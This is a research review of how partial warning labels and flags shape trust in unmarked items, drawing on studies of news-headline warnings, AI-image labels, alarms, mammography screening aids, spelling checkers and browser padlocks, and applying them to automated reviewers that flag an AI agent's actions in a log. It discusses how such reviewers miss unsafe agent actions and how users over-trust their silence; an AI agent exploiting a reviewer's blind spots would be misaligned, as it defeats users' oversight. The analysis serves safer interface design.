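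Much of the other research on warnings offers little evidence about unmarked items. Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed existing studies and concluded that labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, in which most of the false posts carried labels. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), the labels cut belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. The researchers also think the fear that labels will backfire, by making people who distrust fact-checkers believe a labeled story more, is probably overstated. That fear is separate from the question of how labels affect belief in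 unlabeled stories.

Some experiments cannot show whether people trust unmarked falsehoods too much, because they mark every false item. The experiment in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* put a flag or note on every misleading post in its treatment groups. The trial in *User Interface Designs to Address Cancer Misinformation* showed participants simulated feeds of 80 posts, with two false claims about cancer in each feed, and both claims carried a prompt whenever prompts were in use. These studies are good tests of whether a warning works, but an agent interface with such complete coverage would not have the problem of missing signals.

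Evidence from live platforms is harder to get. Pennycook and colleagues complained that Facebook had made it extremely difficult for academics to run their own studies there. According to a summary in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman found that labels on Twitter did not change how people interacted with posts overall, though well-explained warnings could reduce interaction. Quartz's *The risk of putting warning labels on election misinformation* reported that researchers disagreed about whether labels change the total spread of misinformation on a platform. Neither finding settles how labels affect total spread, which is the outcome the break-even calculation is meant to predict.

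The case for an implied truth effect from text warnings therefore rests mainly on Pennycook and colleagues' two experiments. The null results are compatible with a small effect, or with no effect where the warnings look informal. The second experiment found a much larger effect than the first, but it also used a more prominent warning, marked a higher share of headlines, stated a coverage figure and asked about sharing instead of accuracy. Any of these differences could have increased the effect.

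### Labels in the wrong place

All these experiments put warnings only on false headlines. Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, ran three experiments with 1,313 participants and misplaced some of the labels. Participants relied on the labels to decide which news to trust, even when the labels were wrong. Horne and Nevo explain this as a habit formed because most warnings readers have seen came from humans and were correct. Following them is therefore usually a sensible shortcut, and readers keep using it where errors are more common.

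The finding concerns labels that people can see, but the explanation could also apply to missing labels. Someone who has used an agent whose reviewer checks every action may learn to treat unmarked lines as fine, and keep doing so with a product that checks only a tenth of actions. Participants in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments had little chance to form such a habit, because each saw at most 32 headlines. Horne and Nevo conclude that choosing carefully what to label matters more than trying to label every false item. For flag-only marking, that advice has a drawback, because readers may take any unlabeled false item as checked.

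### From strangers' headlines to a delegated task

Politics had little influence on the implied truth effect. In the first experiment, the effect was about the same size whether or not a headline suited the participant's views, and it did not differ between supporters of the two parties. The second experiment showed one exception, a larger effect among Republicans for true headlines that favored their side. Readers could make inferences about what checkers have covered with any material, including calendar entries and hotel payments. If they trusted unmarked headlines mostly because they wanted to believe them, there would be little reason to expect the same effect with entries and payments.

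Half of the headlines were false, however, whereas only 10% of actions in the worked example for agents are unsafe. In the second experiment, a blank cut the chance that a headline was false from 50% to 20%. In the agent example, a blank cuts the chance that an action is unsafe from 10% to 6.4%. Agent users who reason well therefore have less to gain from reading the blanks, and the change in their trust may be harder to measure.

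Users also know more about their own task than a reader knows about a stranger's headline. Someone who asked for a hotel booking doesn't need a flag to be suspicious of a step that deletes calendar entries. Users lose this advantage when they don't understand a step, such as a long shell command, and may then have only the presence or absence of a mark to judge it by.

It is less clear how real consequences would affect the results. Saying "yes, I'd share that" in a survey has no real consequences, although Pennycook and colleagues cite evidence that headlines people say they would share also spread more on Twitter. With an agent, money may be at stake, which could make users read the log more carefully. But the action may already be over by the time they see it, and then their main decision is whether to open the line. The headline experiments measured ratings and willingness to share. Pennycook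 and colleagues left the closest equivalent, clicking through to the full article, for future work.

The experiments also made people consider every headline. Altay and colleagues point out that asking someone to rate a post draws attention to its accuracy, which people seldom think about as they scroll. Nobody asks agent users to rate each line of a log, and they will give many lines no thought. Flags are probably also much rarer in agent logs. In the warning groups, a quarter of the headlines carried a tag in the first experiment and more than a third did in the second, while an agent's log might show one flag in a thousand lines. A user who has never seen a flag has little reason to wonder what the absence of one means.

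Two of Pennycook and colleagues' worries about news apply almost unchanged to agents. First, warnings can arrive late. A leaked email suggested that Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it, and until then the story looked like any other unmarked one. An agent's log has the same gap, though probably a shorter one, if a reviewer checks actions after they are finished. Second, fact-checkers usually tag only blatant fabrications, so the tags may lend credibility to unmarked stories that are slanted or misleading. Similarly, if a reviewer looks only for unauthorized payments, a user could become less likely to notice that an authorized payment went to the wrong hotel.

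## Experiments on partly labeled AI images

The "AI-generated" labels now common on social media concern only how an image was made, unlike a warning on a headline, which concerns whether the story is true. Many AI images don't carry a label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* explains that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube rely largely on uploaders to declare AI images. A screenshot is enough to remove the hidden data that would otherwise identify them. The EU's AI Act set August 2026 as the start of its labeling duties, according to *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), but a legal duty doesn't guarantee that every uploader will comply.

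First Draft asked early on, in *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, whether labeling some media would create an "implied un-manipulated effect". Researchers now call this the implied authenticity effect, in which people rate unlabeled images as more authentic when other images carry AI labels.

### A feed with half its AI images labeled

In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in Instagram's layout (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, 2026). Six posts contained real photographs from news outlets, and six contained images made or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images were labeled "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether the event in each image had really happened,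 and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

Either label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a cue to be careful, without thinking much about its wording. They may be right, but the small print under "Misleading" also mentioned artificial intelligence, so the two labels gave much the same information.

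Ratings of unlabeled images rose by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), or 0.057 standard deviations. The increase was about a fifth of the label's own effect and slightly more than the 0.011 that Pennycook and colleagues found in their first headline experiment.

Only part of this gain was misplaced. Authentic photographs gained a statistically significant 0.024, while unlabeled AI images gained 0.011, which was not significant. But the true gains could well be equal, since the estimated difference between them was 0.012 with a standard error of 0.013. The results therefore don't show that missing labels help people recognize real photographs and do no harm otherwise. The researchers had planned their sample around effects of 15 percentage points, and they call the evidence for a difference weak.

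A rational reader who thought that labels catch few AI images would not expect much difference either. Unlabeled authentic photographs were rated about 0.63 on average and unlabeled AI images about 0.27. If we treat these ratings as probabilities, the formula for flag-only marking implies that a reader who thinks labels catch a tenth of AI images and never land on real ones should raise the first figure by 0.024 and the second by 0.021. The results are compatible with increases this small. Since the labels in fact caught half of the AI images, someone who knew the design should have raised the figures by 0.14 and 0.16. As with headlines, people on average inferred much less from missing labels than the design justified.

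Real photographs might still plausibly gain more from a missing label. In the study *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, participants correctly identified 81.81% of AI-generated political images but only 64.14% of authentic ones. If people wrongly doubt more than a third of real photographs, a missing label can correct some of that doubt, whereas it does little for an image that already looks fake. One of the German study's AI images, of British police with imams, averaged only 0.11 even without a label.

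The break-even formula from the headline experiments gives a fairly encouraging result here. Belief rose by 0.011 for unlabeled AI images and fell by 0.092 for labeled ones, so labels would lower average belief in AI images once they covered about 11% of them. If the rise were really 0.019, the threshold would be 17%. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn against relying on such ratios, because even a small rise in belief could matter across a large platform. The formula accounts for the number of unlabeled images but treats them all as equally harmful. People who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid a label, so the images that escape labeling may be the most harmful.

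The participants were also young and skilled with the internet. Their average age was 31, and only four were 65 or older. It is unknown whether older users would infer more or less from a missing label.

### Larger surveys and a near-zero result

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the largest test, two survey experiments in which 11,044 respondents judged political news posts. Seeing labels on some images made respondents rate unlabeled content as more authentic. This is the best evidence that the effect exists, because the experiments had more than twelve times as many participants as the German study. However, respondents' ratings of the content's authenticity are different from belief in the claims that came with it.

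*It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) found only limited evidence that seeing labeled AI images makes people more likely to think that humans made later, unlabeled AI images. In a follow-up to the paper's first experiment, the total effect was close to zero. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to the labels making unlabeled images seem more authentic by comparison while also making people more skeptical of images in general, so that the two influences canceled out.

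This explanation fits the Bayesian account, in which frequent flags are also a reason to trust unmarked items less. Suppose a reader assumes that 10% of images in a feed are AI-made, then sees some labels and guesses that half of the AI-made images are labeled. If the reader still estimates that 10% are AI-made, the chance that an unlabeled image is authentic rises from 90% to about 95%. But if the labels lead the reader to raise that estimate to 18%, the chance is back at about 90%. Readers can therefore infer authenticity from a missing label even when the total effect is zero. The two influences are harder to establish than the total because researchers cannot easily assign skepticism at random, as they can with labels.

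The difference in materials could explain much of the apparent disagreement between these results. Sanderson and colleagues looked for a rise among AI images, and the German study found no significant rise for those either. Its clearest gain was for real photographs. Confirming this explanation would require separate results for real and AI-made images from the larger surveys.

The studies also asked different questions. Sanderson and colleagues found that labels changed how much people thought humans had been involved in making an image, but not whether they thought it was truthful. In Germany, labels clearly lowered ratings of whether the event had happened. An effect on unlabeled images might also appear for only some questions.

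Participants' prior expectations could matter too. Someone who already assumes that a feed is full of AI images learns little from the first label about how common they are, so the label would mainly reassure them about the unlabeled ones. Someone who had not thought about AI images may become more suspicious of everything. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed that they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing, which supports the idea that beliefs about the mix matter.

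If this applies to agents, the same flags could lower one user's trust in unmarked actions and raise another's, depending on how many mistakes each expected. An average across both users could show no effect even though the second had become too confident.

### From the origin of an image to the truth of a claim

These studies involve separate judgments about who made the image, whether the event it shows happened, and whether the claim in the post is true. For example, a real photograph of a 2014 house fire can accompany a false claim that the fire destroyed Sean Combs's mansion this year, and an AI-made picture of litter in Paris can illustrate a true report about a garbage collectors' strike.

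In the German study, the first two judgments coincided almost perfectly, because the photographs showed real events and the AI images showed invented or altered ones. One image was hard to classify because it was a real picture of the activist Greta Thunberg with the words on her sign changed. Pawelczyk and colleagues concede that "AI-generated" might be a misleading label for such an edit.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people from the United States and the EU for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Each participant saw 24 posts and said whether they believed the claim in each one. Each post paired a real or AI-made image with a true or false claim, with six posts per combination. A control group saw no labels but knew that some images were AI-made. In a second group, every AI image carried an "AI-generated" label. In a third, one-third of the images were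 mislabeled, so some real photographs had a label and some AI images had none.

Half of the claims were false whichever kind of image accompanied them, so the labels gave no information about truth in this experiment. Participants used them anyway. The odds ratios that Höltervennhoff and colleagues published imply roughly these rates of belief for a typical participant and post, with the second and third groups combined:

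| Image and claim | Believed without labels in the feed | Believed with labels in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made image, false claim | 16% | 14% |
| AI-made image, true claim | 45% | 40% |
| Real photograph, false claim | 28% | 32% |
| Real photograph, true claim | 35% | 36% |

Each row contains different claims, so only the change within a row is informative. The first three changes are statistically significant and the last is not. Labels slightly reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but they increased belief in false claims with real photographs by about as much and reduced belief in true claims with AI images by more. Overall, participants became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though this difference was only just statistically significant.

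The rise for false claims with real photographs is the result most relevant to missing signals. In the group with correct labels, people who took a missing label to mean "a human made this" were right. They went wrong if they then treated the real photograph as support for the claim beside it. Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend labeling as much AI content as possible to limit the implied authenticity effect. Labeling more of it would reduce mistakes about who made an image, but it would not stop people from treating a real photograph as evidence for a false claim.

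Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have assumed that the platform labels everything false, or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and away from older tricks such as using a photograph out of context. Both explanations predict that true claims with real photographs should also gain, but these barely changed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also report that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they put AI labels on text headlines, so the effect may depend on the medium.

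Participants who saw mislabeled images believed false claims with AI images more often than participants who saw correct labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that labels in a feed make people more likely to fall for unlabeled AI images. But this comparison is weaker evidence about missing labels than it might seem. Some of the AI images in the mislabeled group had no warning label, which would raise belief even if nobody took the missing label as a sign that the image was real. A better test would compare those unlabeled images with the same images in the control group.

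People relied on the labels despite having doubts about them. Among participants who saw only correct labels, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, although the question itself may have suggested this to them. The labels had no measurable effect on people's confidence in their answers. If the same is true of agent interfaces, asking users how confident they feel would be a poor way to detect false assurance.

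Höltervennhoff told Koltermann that people "become more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". The survey doesn't quite support the part about caution, because participants' general tendency to call claims false was about the same with and without labels. It seems more likely that labels made participants doubt one kind of post more and another kind less.

Treating an AI label as a warning may be sensible outside the laboratory. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they had to make some by rewriting the captions of false ones. Fact-checkers mostly examine suspicious posts, so this shortage is weak evidence about AI images in general, but it suggests how people might have learned to associate AI images with false posts. The lack of a label is a weaker sign that a post is true, because misleading posts often use real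 photographs.

People do not always read the label as a warning, either. The Debrief reported on a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* in which AI labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* argues that a label puts an item in a category and provides no evidence about the item itself. Readers' conclusions then depend on what they already think of the category.

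### What a review badge certifies

A review badge in an agent's log could mislead users in a similar way. In the Lisbon example, a badge on the hotel payment would mean only that the payment was within what the user had asked for, not that the agent had booked the right dates or that 240 euros was the price the hotel had quoted. If the agent had paid for the wrong week, the reviewer could still have followed its own standard correctly in passing the payment, and a user who read the badge as "this booking is correct" would be falsely reassured about an action that had been reviewed.

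Missing flags and labels have the same problem, because they don't tell people what they most want to know. Even if the reviewer checks every action, a missing flag may show only that the payment was authorized, just as a missing label showed only that a photograph was real.

More detailed labels might help people understand what a mark covers. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) tested three levels of label detail on AI images with 105 people. Participants found the more detailed labels clearer, more informative and more trustworthy, and engaged with the posts as much as before. But people could also infer too much from a label they trust more. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an experiment that gave 595 social media users fuller information about the history of images in a simulated feed. This lowered their trust in deceptive media,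 but in some circumstances it also lowered their trust in truthful media. For an agent, "payment matches your request; dates not checked" would probably be safer than a longer account of how the reviewer works, because users can see which property nobody checked.

None of these experiments tested a mark of approval, so applying their results on AI labels to review badges relies on analogy. The effects were also only a few percentage points, in posts where people could examine the picture and use what they knew about the news. A log line such as "Paid 240 euros to Hotel Aurora" has no picture to examine, so the mark beside it could have more influence. Users' knowledge of their own task helps only if the log shows the booking dates and users don't skip the line because of its badge.

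## Studies of alarms, screening aids and text checkers that stay silent

Ratings of headlines and images show what people believe about unmarked items, but not whether they look at those items less carefully. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have measured this with alarms and medical aids. Most of these devices combine flag-only marking with full coverage, meaning they examine everything and mark only what looks wrong. A blank from such a device means the item was checked, but it still misleads when the device has missed a danger.

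### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, distinguished between complying with an alarm and relying on it. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, which he wrote with Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert sounds and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert. A driver shows compliance by braking at a collision warning, and reliance by changing lanes without looking because the warning is silent. If we treat an agent's approval prompts as alarms, a user who skips the log lines that had no prompt is showing reliance.

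In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) write that too much compliance leads people to act on false alarms, while too much reliance leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because nothing prompted them. False assurance about unmarked actions would cause errors of omission.

Rational users would comply with alarms to the extent that they are usually right, and rely on silence to the extent that it is usually right. These two kinds of accuracy depend on different properties of the device. In the worked example, if a reviewer checked every action, caught 80% of unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, 2.3% of unflagged actions would be unsafe. That figure would rise to only 4.3% if the reviewer wrongly flagged 50% of safe actions, but to 8.6% if it caught only 20% of unsafe ones. Someone deciding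 whether to trust silence should therefore care mostly about how often the reviewer misses unsafe actions.

### Misses and false alarms in a monitoring task

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people follow this logic. They paid 32 students to do two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place. They also watched a gauge, which was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key if it left its safe range. The gauge left that range in 40 of the 80 test trials.

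One group had no help, and the other three had a voice alert. One alert was perfect, another gave 32 false alarms, and the third missed 32 of the 40 failures. Dixon and colleagues told participants which kind of error to expect.

| Alert | Alarms that were correct | Silences that were correct | Response time to true alarms | Correct silences that participants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 seconds | 93% |
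| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 seconds | 92% |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 0.37 seconds | 82% |

As expected, participants with the miss-prone alert stopped relying on its silence, though they still responded quickly when it sounded. They accepted its silence in only 5% of the cases where it missed a failure. This extra checking probably hurt performance on the joystick task, where the two groups with unreliable alerts did worse, on average, than the group with no alert.

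False alarms did more damage than predicted. Participants whose alert gave false alarms responded slowly to true ones, as expected, but while the alert was silent they also did worse on the joystick task than the group with the perfect alert. They were apparently still watching the gauge, even though this alert never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the device as a whole. If this applies to agents, frequent needless approval prompts could make users too wary of unprompted actions instead of too trusting.

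The 5% figure is encouraging, but the study's conditions were unusually favorable. Failures were common, participants knew that the alert missed some of them, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had been right. Agent users seldom get this feedback. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the user may not find out for weeks.

### Cancers that a screening aid did not mark

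The best-known evidence that silence can mislead experts comes from computer-aided detection (CAD), an older type of medical software that marked areas of a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) that might show cancer. A UK trial had found that CAD made no significant difference to the average accuracy of 50 film readers. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what happened when the software failed.

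The researchers assembled 60 cases, half of them with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers from the trial saw the cases with the software's marks. These readers did so poorly that the researchers then gave the same cases without marks to 19 other readers, to see whether the cases were simply hard. The table shows how often readers made the right decision, which was to recall women with cancer for further tests and not to recall the others.

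| Cases | Correct with CAD | Correct without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with CAD recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the films, but when Alberdi and colleagues removed the six most doubtful cancers from the whole set, a large gap remained (33% with CAD and 54% without). But readers with CAD were more often right about healthy cases that had no marks.

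The effect of the missing marks may be smaller than 25 percentage points. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with CAD recalled fewer women in every category, even those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. The difference for those correctly marked cancers was nine points and not statistically significant. But if it arose because the readers with CAD were less skilled or more cautious about recalling women, the missing marks would account for about 16 points of the 25-point gap.

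The readers with CAD also had good reason to trust the absence of a mark. In each of the trial's three sets of cases, the software had left only one or two cancers and 6 to 11 healthy cases unmarked, so an unmarked case had an 8% to 25% chance of being a cancer. In the new set the chance was 33%. The researchers did not tell readers that the software would miss more cancers, because they wanted the readers to behave as before. The experiment therefore tested what happens when a device gets worse without its users' knowledge. Agent users could face the same situation after a developer changes the automatic reviewer or gives the agent a new tool that the reviewer handles badly.

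When CAD software leaves a cancer unmarked, a reader may search the image less thoroughly and never see it, or may see something suspicious and dismiss it because the software did not mark it. Dismissing an area for that reason is a misuse of CAD, whose makers meant it to draw attention to areas, not to judge them. Similarly, someone reading an agent's log might skip an unmarked payment, or might notice an odd amount and assume that the reviewer would have caught a real problem.

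### Faster reading with newer software

Today's screening software misses far less than CAD did, so readers have better reason to rely on it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in Germany. The software tagged 57% of exams as "normal". If a radiologist passed an exam that the software rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted a second look. This is a form of two-sided marking, but the software had not skipped the unmarked exams. It had checked them and could not classify them confidently.

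Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on exams with no tag. A clearly healthy breast takes less time to read anyway, so this difference doesn't prove that the tag made them hurry. Reading times from the group without AI support would have shown whether it did, but the researchers could not measure them.

The software also classified the exams read without AI support, but didn't show radiologists the result, which allows a more useful comparison. Among exams it considered normal, screening found 20 cancers in 154,891 exams with AI support and 25 in 107,164 without it, or 1.3 and 2.3 per 10,000. Reliance on the tag would produce this pattern. But the numbers are small, and radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the software, so the groups may have differed. Radiologists also recalled a slightly larger share of these women in the AI group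 (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which doesn't suggest that they were accepting the tag without checking the exam.

Even if reliance explained the whole difference, it would account for about 16 overlooked cancers. In the same group, 204 women were diagnosed with cancer after a radiologist accepted one of the software's alerts, although a second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway. Overall, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that screening with AI support found 17.6% more cancers. If a device is good enough, its silence can make people less careful and still leave them better off, because they gain more from the flags than they lose on the unflagged items.

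### Why less checking did not cost detection in Sweden

A trial in southwest Sweden provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their exams between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every exam. In the AI-supported group, software first gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that one radiologist then read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in exams scored 8 or higher, but radiologists first looked at the images without these marks.

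Screening with AI support needed 44.2% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, as Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers over two years. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out a 20% increase, the most the researchers had said they would accept. AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of the cancers and standard reading 73.8%, with equally few false alarms.

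Detection did not suffer because the trial removed second readings where they had little to find. Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 80,000 women:

| Risk score | Readers | Exams | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

A second radiologist would have had to read thousands of exams with scores from 1 to 7 to have any chance of finding one more cancer. One in 14 exams with a score of 10 showed cancer, and two radiologists still read the exams with that score. The marks and radiologists' closer attention to high-scoring exams probably both helped find the extra cancers. The trial tested the whole procedure at once, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

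This matches the earlier calculation in which a reviewer checked only high-risk actions, and the actions it skipped were safer than the ones it passed. But in the Swedish trial, exams that got less checking were still read by one radiologist instead of two, whereas an agent's unchecked action may have had no reviewer of any kind. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that in Germany, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI if nobody had read the exams tagged "normal". That estimate counts only cancers that screening found, so it leaves out any that both the software and the radiologists missed.

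The Swedish display also showed a score for every exam, so a radiologist who saw no marks on an image could still see that the software rated it, say, a 3. In this report's terms, that is close to full marking, so the trial's good results don't show how radiologists would have treated exams that simply lacked a warning.

Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence radiologists and designed the trial to take advantage of this. They hoped a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms and a high score would make them less likely to miss a cancer. They concluded that the influence did no apparent harm, because the rate of false positives stayed the same. However, false positives are a sign of too much compliance, while too much reliance would show up as missed cancers, so the later count of interval cancers is the better test. That count is reassuring about the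 procedure as a whole, although larger gains elsewhere could mask some loss of care on low-score exams. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on the software over time.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, describes two other prospective studies with similar results. One found that replacing one of two radiologists with AI did not reduce detection. In the other, conducted in South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each exam, radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The reviewers advise against averaging these results with the Swedish ones because the studies addressed different questions.

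### Text checkers and highlighted answers

A spelling checker examines every word but recognizes only some errors. If someone types "form" instead of "from", a simple checker leaves it alone because "form" is also a word. In a proofreading experiment published in 2005, Galletta and colleagues reported that people who had a spelling and grammar checker switched on did worse on errors it had left unflagged than people who worked without it. As with the mammograms, the checker had examined the text containing these errors but had not recognized them. A missing underline means only that the checker found no errors of the kinds it can recognize, so the sentence may still be wrong.

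Highlights in text written by language models may have nothing to do with checking. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in their answers that came from the user's question. They then asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading problems were correct, with up to two minutes for each answer. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

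Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for students without them. They recognized more of the correct answers (84.5% vs. 78.8%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (54.8% vs. 72.2%). Scores varied widely between students. If the two groups were about the same size, the drop on wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain on correct answers could be.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve people's accuracy in practice, because models are right more often than not. If their figures are right, this holds when more than about 75% of answers are correct. But even when overall accuracy improves, a larger share of the answers people accept can be wrong. If 90% of answers are correct, 5.6% of the answers students accept would be wrong with highlights and 3.8% without. For an agent that acts on whatever the user accepts, the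 error rate among accepted answers matters more than overall accuracy.

The experiment measured how highlights affect trust in an answer as a whole. It did not test whether students trusted highlighted and unhighlighted parts differently, so it is only indirect evidence about missing marks. It shows that marks can create unearned trust even when no one has checked anything. An agent's log that links each step to the user's request might have a similar effect.

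Highlighting only the doubtful passages would be closer to a flag. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that could support such a display. It divides a model's answer into short claims and scores how uncertain the model is about each. In the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", it might give "Polish physicist" a score of 0.08 and the wrong date, 1901, a score of 0.81. If an interface highlighted only the date, readers might assume the rest had been checked. This is conjecture, because the experiments evaluate the accuracy of the scores, not how readers interpret them.

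That assumption may not hold, because the tool learns its scores from how often a claim lacks support when the model answers the same question again. A model that repeats a mistake every time would therefore look certain, and the tool would probably not highlight the mistake. The passages most likely to mislead readers would then be among those without highlights.

### What behavior adds to opinions, and how far to trust silence

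People's opinions about a device can be a poor guide to how they use it. In their 2009 review, Alberdi and colleagues note that CAD could mislead readers even when they said they mistrusted it. Of the 20 readers who had used CAD in the 2004 experiment, 10 filled in a questionnaire afterward. Four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, although the share had roughly doubled. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting, even though detection had fallen.

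Poor detection alone doesn't show that readers trusted the silence. The 2009 review points out that false marks take time and attention to dismiss, which can leave readers too rushed or overloaded to finish searching. They could then miss unmarked cancers without believing that the silence meant anything. The distinction matters for agents because explaining what a blank means would help a user who trusts it too much, but not one worn out by twenty needless prompts.

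Whatever the cause, the harm depends on how much the device misses, and trusting its silence is justified only to the extent that the miss rate is low and users know it is. Suppose again that a reviewer checks all of an agent's actions and catches 80% of the unsafe ones. If an update left it catching only a third of them, about the rate for CAD in the 2004 experiment, the share of unflagged actions that are unsafe would rise from 2.3% to 7.2%, while the share of actions with a flag would fall from 12.5% to 7.8%. A user watching the log would see fewer warnings and could easily conclude that the agent had improved.

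Dixon and colleagues' participants avoided this mistake because someone had told them what kind of error to expect. A developer can give users the same help only if it knows the miss rate, and the easiest misses to count are those somebody later noticed. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the screening software gave its highest risk score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found, but to only 45% of interval cancers. Counting only the cancers radiologists had found would have made the software's low scores seem far more trustworthy than they were. The Swedish researchers could correct for this by waiting two years for the missed cancers to appear, but many of an agent's mistakes, such as opening a private file it should not have, may never be noticed.

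## Evidence on badges that mark only what passed

Alarms and screening aids mark danger, whereas a review badge marks what passed. When only passed items carry a badge, a missing one should make users warier, but they have to notice that it is missing and lower their trust enough. Web browsers provide a long record of whether people do this. Since the 1990s, browsers have shown a padlock beside the address of pages loaded over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that nobody else on the network can read or change the data sent over it.

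### Bank customers who logged in without the padlock

For *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues recruited 67 people around Harvard University who were customers of the same bank, and paid them $25 each to look up details in online accounts. Twenty-eight used their own accounts, and the other 39 played the role of a doctor with a test account. Everyone logged in normally once. At the next three logins, the researchers made the connection look less and less safe, although it stayed encrypted.

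The researchers first removed the padlock and the "https" in the address. At the next login, they also removed the picture that each customer had chosen to appear above the password box, and put a notice in its place saying that the bank was upgrading the feature. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without the picture. At the last login, a full-page browser warning replaced the password page.

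| What participants saw | Entered their password | Entered it, own accounts only |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| No personal picture either | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The totals shrink because the researchers dropped anyone whose behavior they could not confirm. When they asked about difficulties with the first of these tasks, no participant mentioned the missing padlock. Three people mentioned HTTPS indicators in the final questionnaire, but only to explain how they had reacted to something else. So at least a few knew about the padlock and still logged in without it.

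The sample is too small to show that nobody reacts to a missing padlock. If 10% of customers would refuse to log in without one, a group of 27 would still contain no refusals about one time in 17. The study also can't distinguish people who didn't notice that something was missing from people who noticed and logged in anyway. The missing picture is especially hard to interpret because the notice gave customers an innocent explanation for it. Everyone also saw the clues in the same order, so those who stopped at the warning page may have grown suspicious earlier. For this reason, Schechter and colleagues say their results cannot rank the clues.

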